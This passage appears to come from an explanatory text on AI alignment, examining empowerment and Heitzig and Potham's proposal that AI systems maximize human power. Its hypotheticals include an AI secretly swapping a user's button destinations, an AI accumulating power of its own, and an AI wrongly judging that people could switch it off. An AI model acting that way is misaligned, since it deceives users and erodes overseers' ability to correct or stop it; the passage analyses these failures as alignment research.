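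Empowerment can be high when effective control is low. Suppose the AI system secretly swaps the destinations, so that button 1 leads to town 2, button 2 to town 3, and so on, with button 8 leading to town 1. Each button still leads to a different town, so her empowerment is still 3 bits, yet she never arrives where she intended. She could learn the new pattern if it stayed the same and she had time to experiment. But a voter may never get that chance, because elections are years apart and the world changes between them.

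The measure also doesn't account for what the outcomes are worth. A prisoner who can choose among eight cells that differ only in their numbers has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone choosing between prison and freedom has only 1 bit. Nobody today can come close to calculating empowerment for a whole society, because that requires a model of what would happen after every available action. The measure is mainly useful for defining control precisely enough to test on small cases, where it can expose a bad indicator.

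### Giving AI systems the goal of increasing human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2025 that AI systems should aim to increase a measure of human power. They define power as the ability to pursue a wide range of goals, so the AI doesn't have to know which goals a person has. Their measure covers the long term and allows for social norms and people's limited rationality. This should make it better than simple empowerment at detecting the swapped buttons, because a person who doesn't know where the buttons lead can't use them to achieve her goals.

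The measure also penalizes inequality and risk. For example, an AI system might be able to give two people 3 bits of empowerment each, or give one 6 bits and the other half a bit. The second option has the larger total, 6.5 against 6. If the system instead adds the square roots of these amounts, the equal split scores higher, at about 3.46 against 3.16. (Heitzig and Potham use a different formula.) Adding up power across people also has a problem that no formula removes, because one person's power is often power over somebody else. An AI system that gave every citizen a weapon would let each of them do more but leave most of them less safe.

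Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such a goal could be safer than having AI systems maximize human welfare directly. An AI system that pursues a mistaken idea of welfare has a reason to stop people from interfering, while one that pursues human power has a reason to let them, because being able to stop or redirect a powerful machine is a large part of having power. If the system got other things wrong, people could then correct it.

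But human power is still a proxy for what people want, and it can fail in the same ways as the others. People give up options when they marry, have children, make promises or settle in one place. An AI system designed to keep their options open might discourage all of these. It might also create large numbers of options that nobody wants, or accumulate great power of its own to protect everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham propose that the system maximize the measure only softly, which is a form of limited optimization. This reduces the dangers but doesn't remove them.

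The AI system would also have to estimate human power from its own model of the world. It might conclude that people could switch it off whenever they liked, because an off switch exists and the law entitles them to use it. But if nobody could run the hospitals or the power grid without the system, people would have much less power than it estimated, and it would not detect anything to correct.
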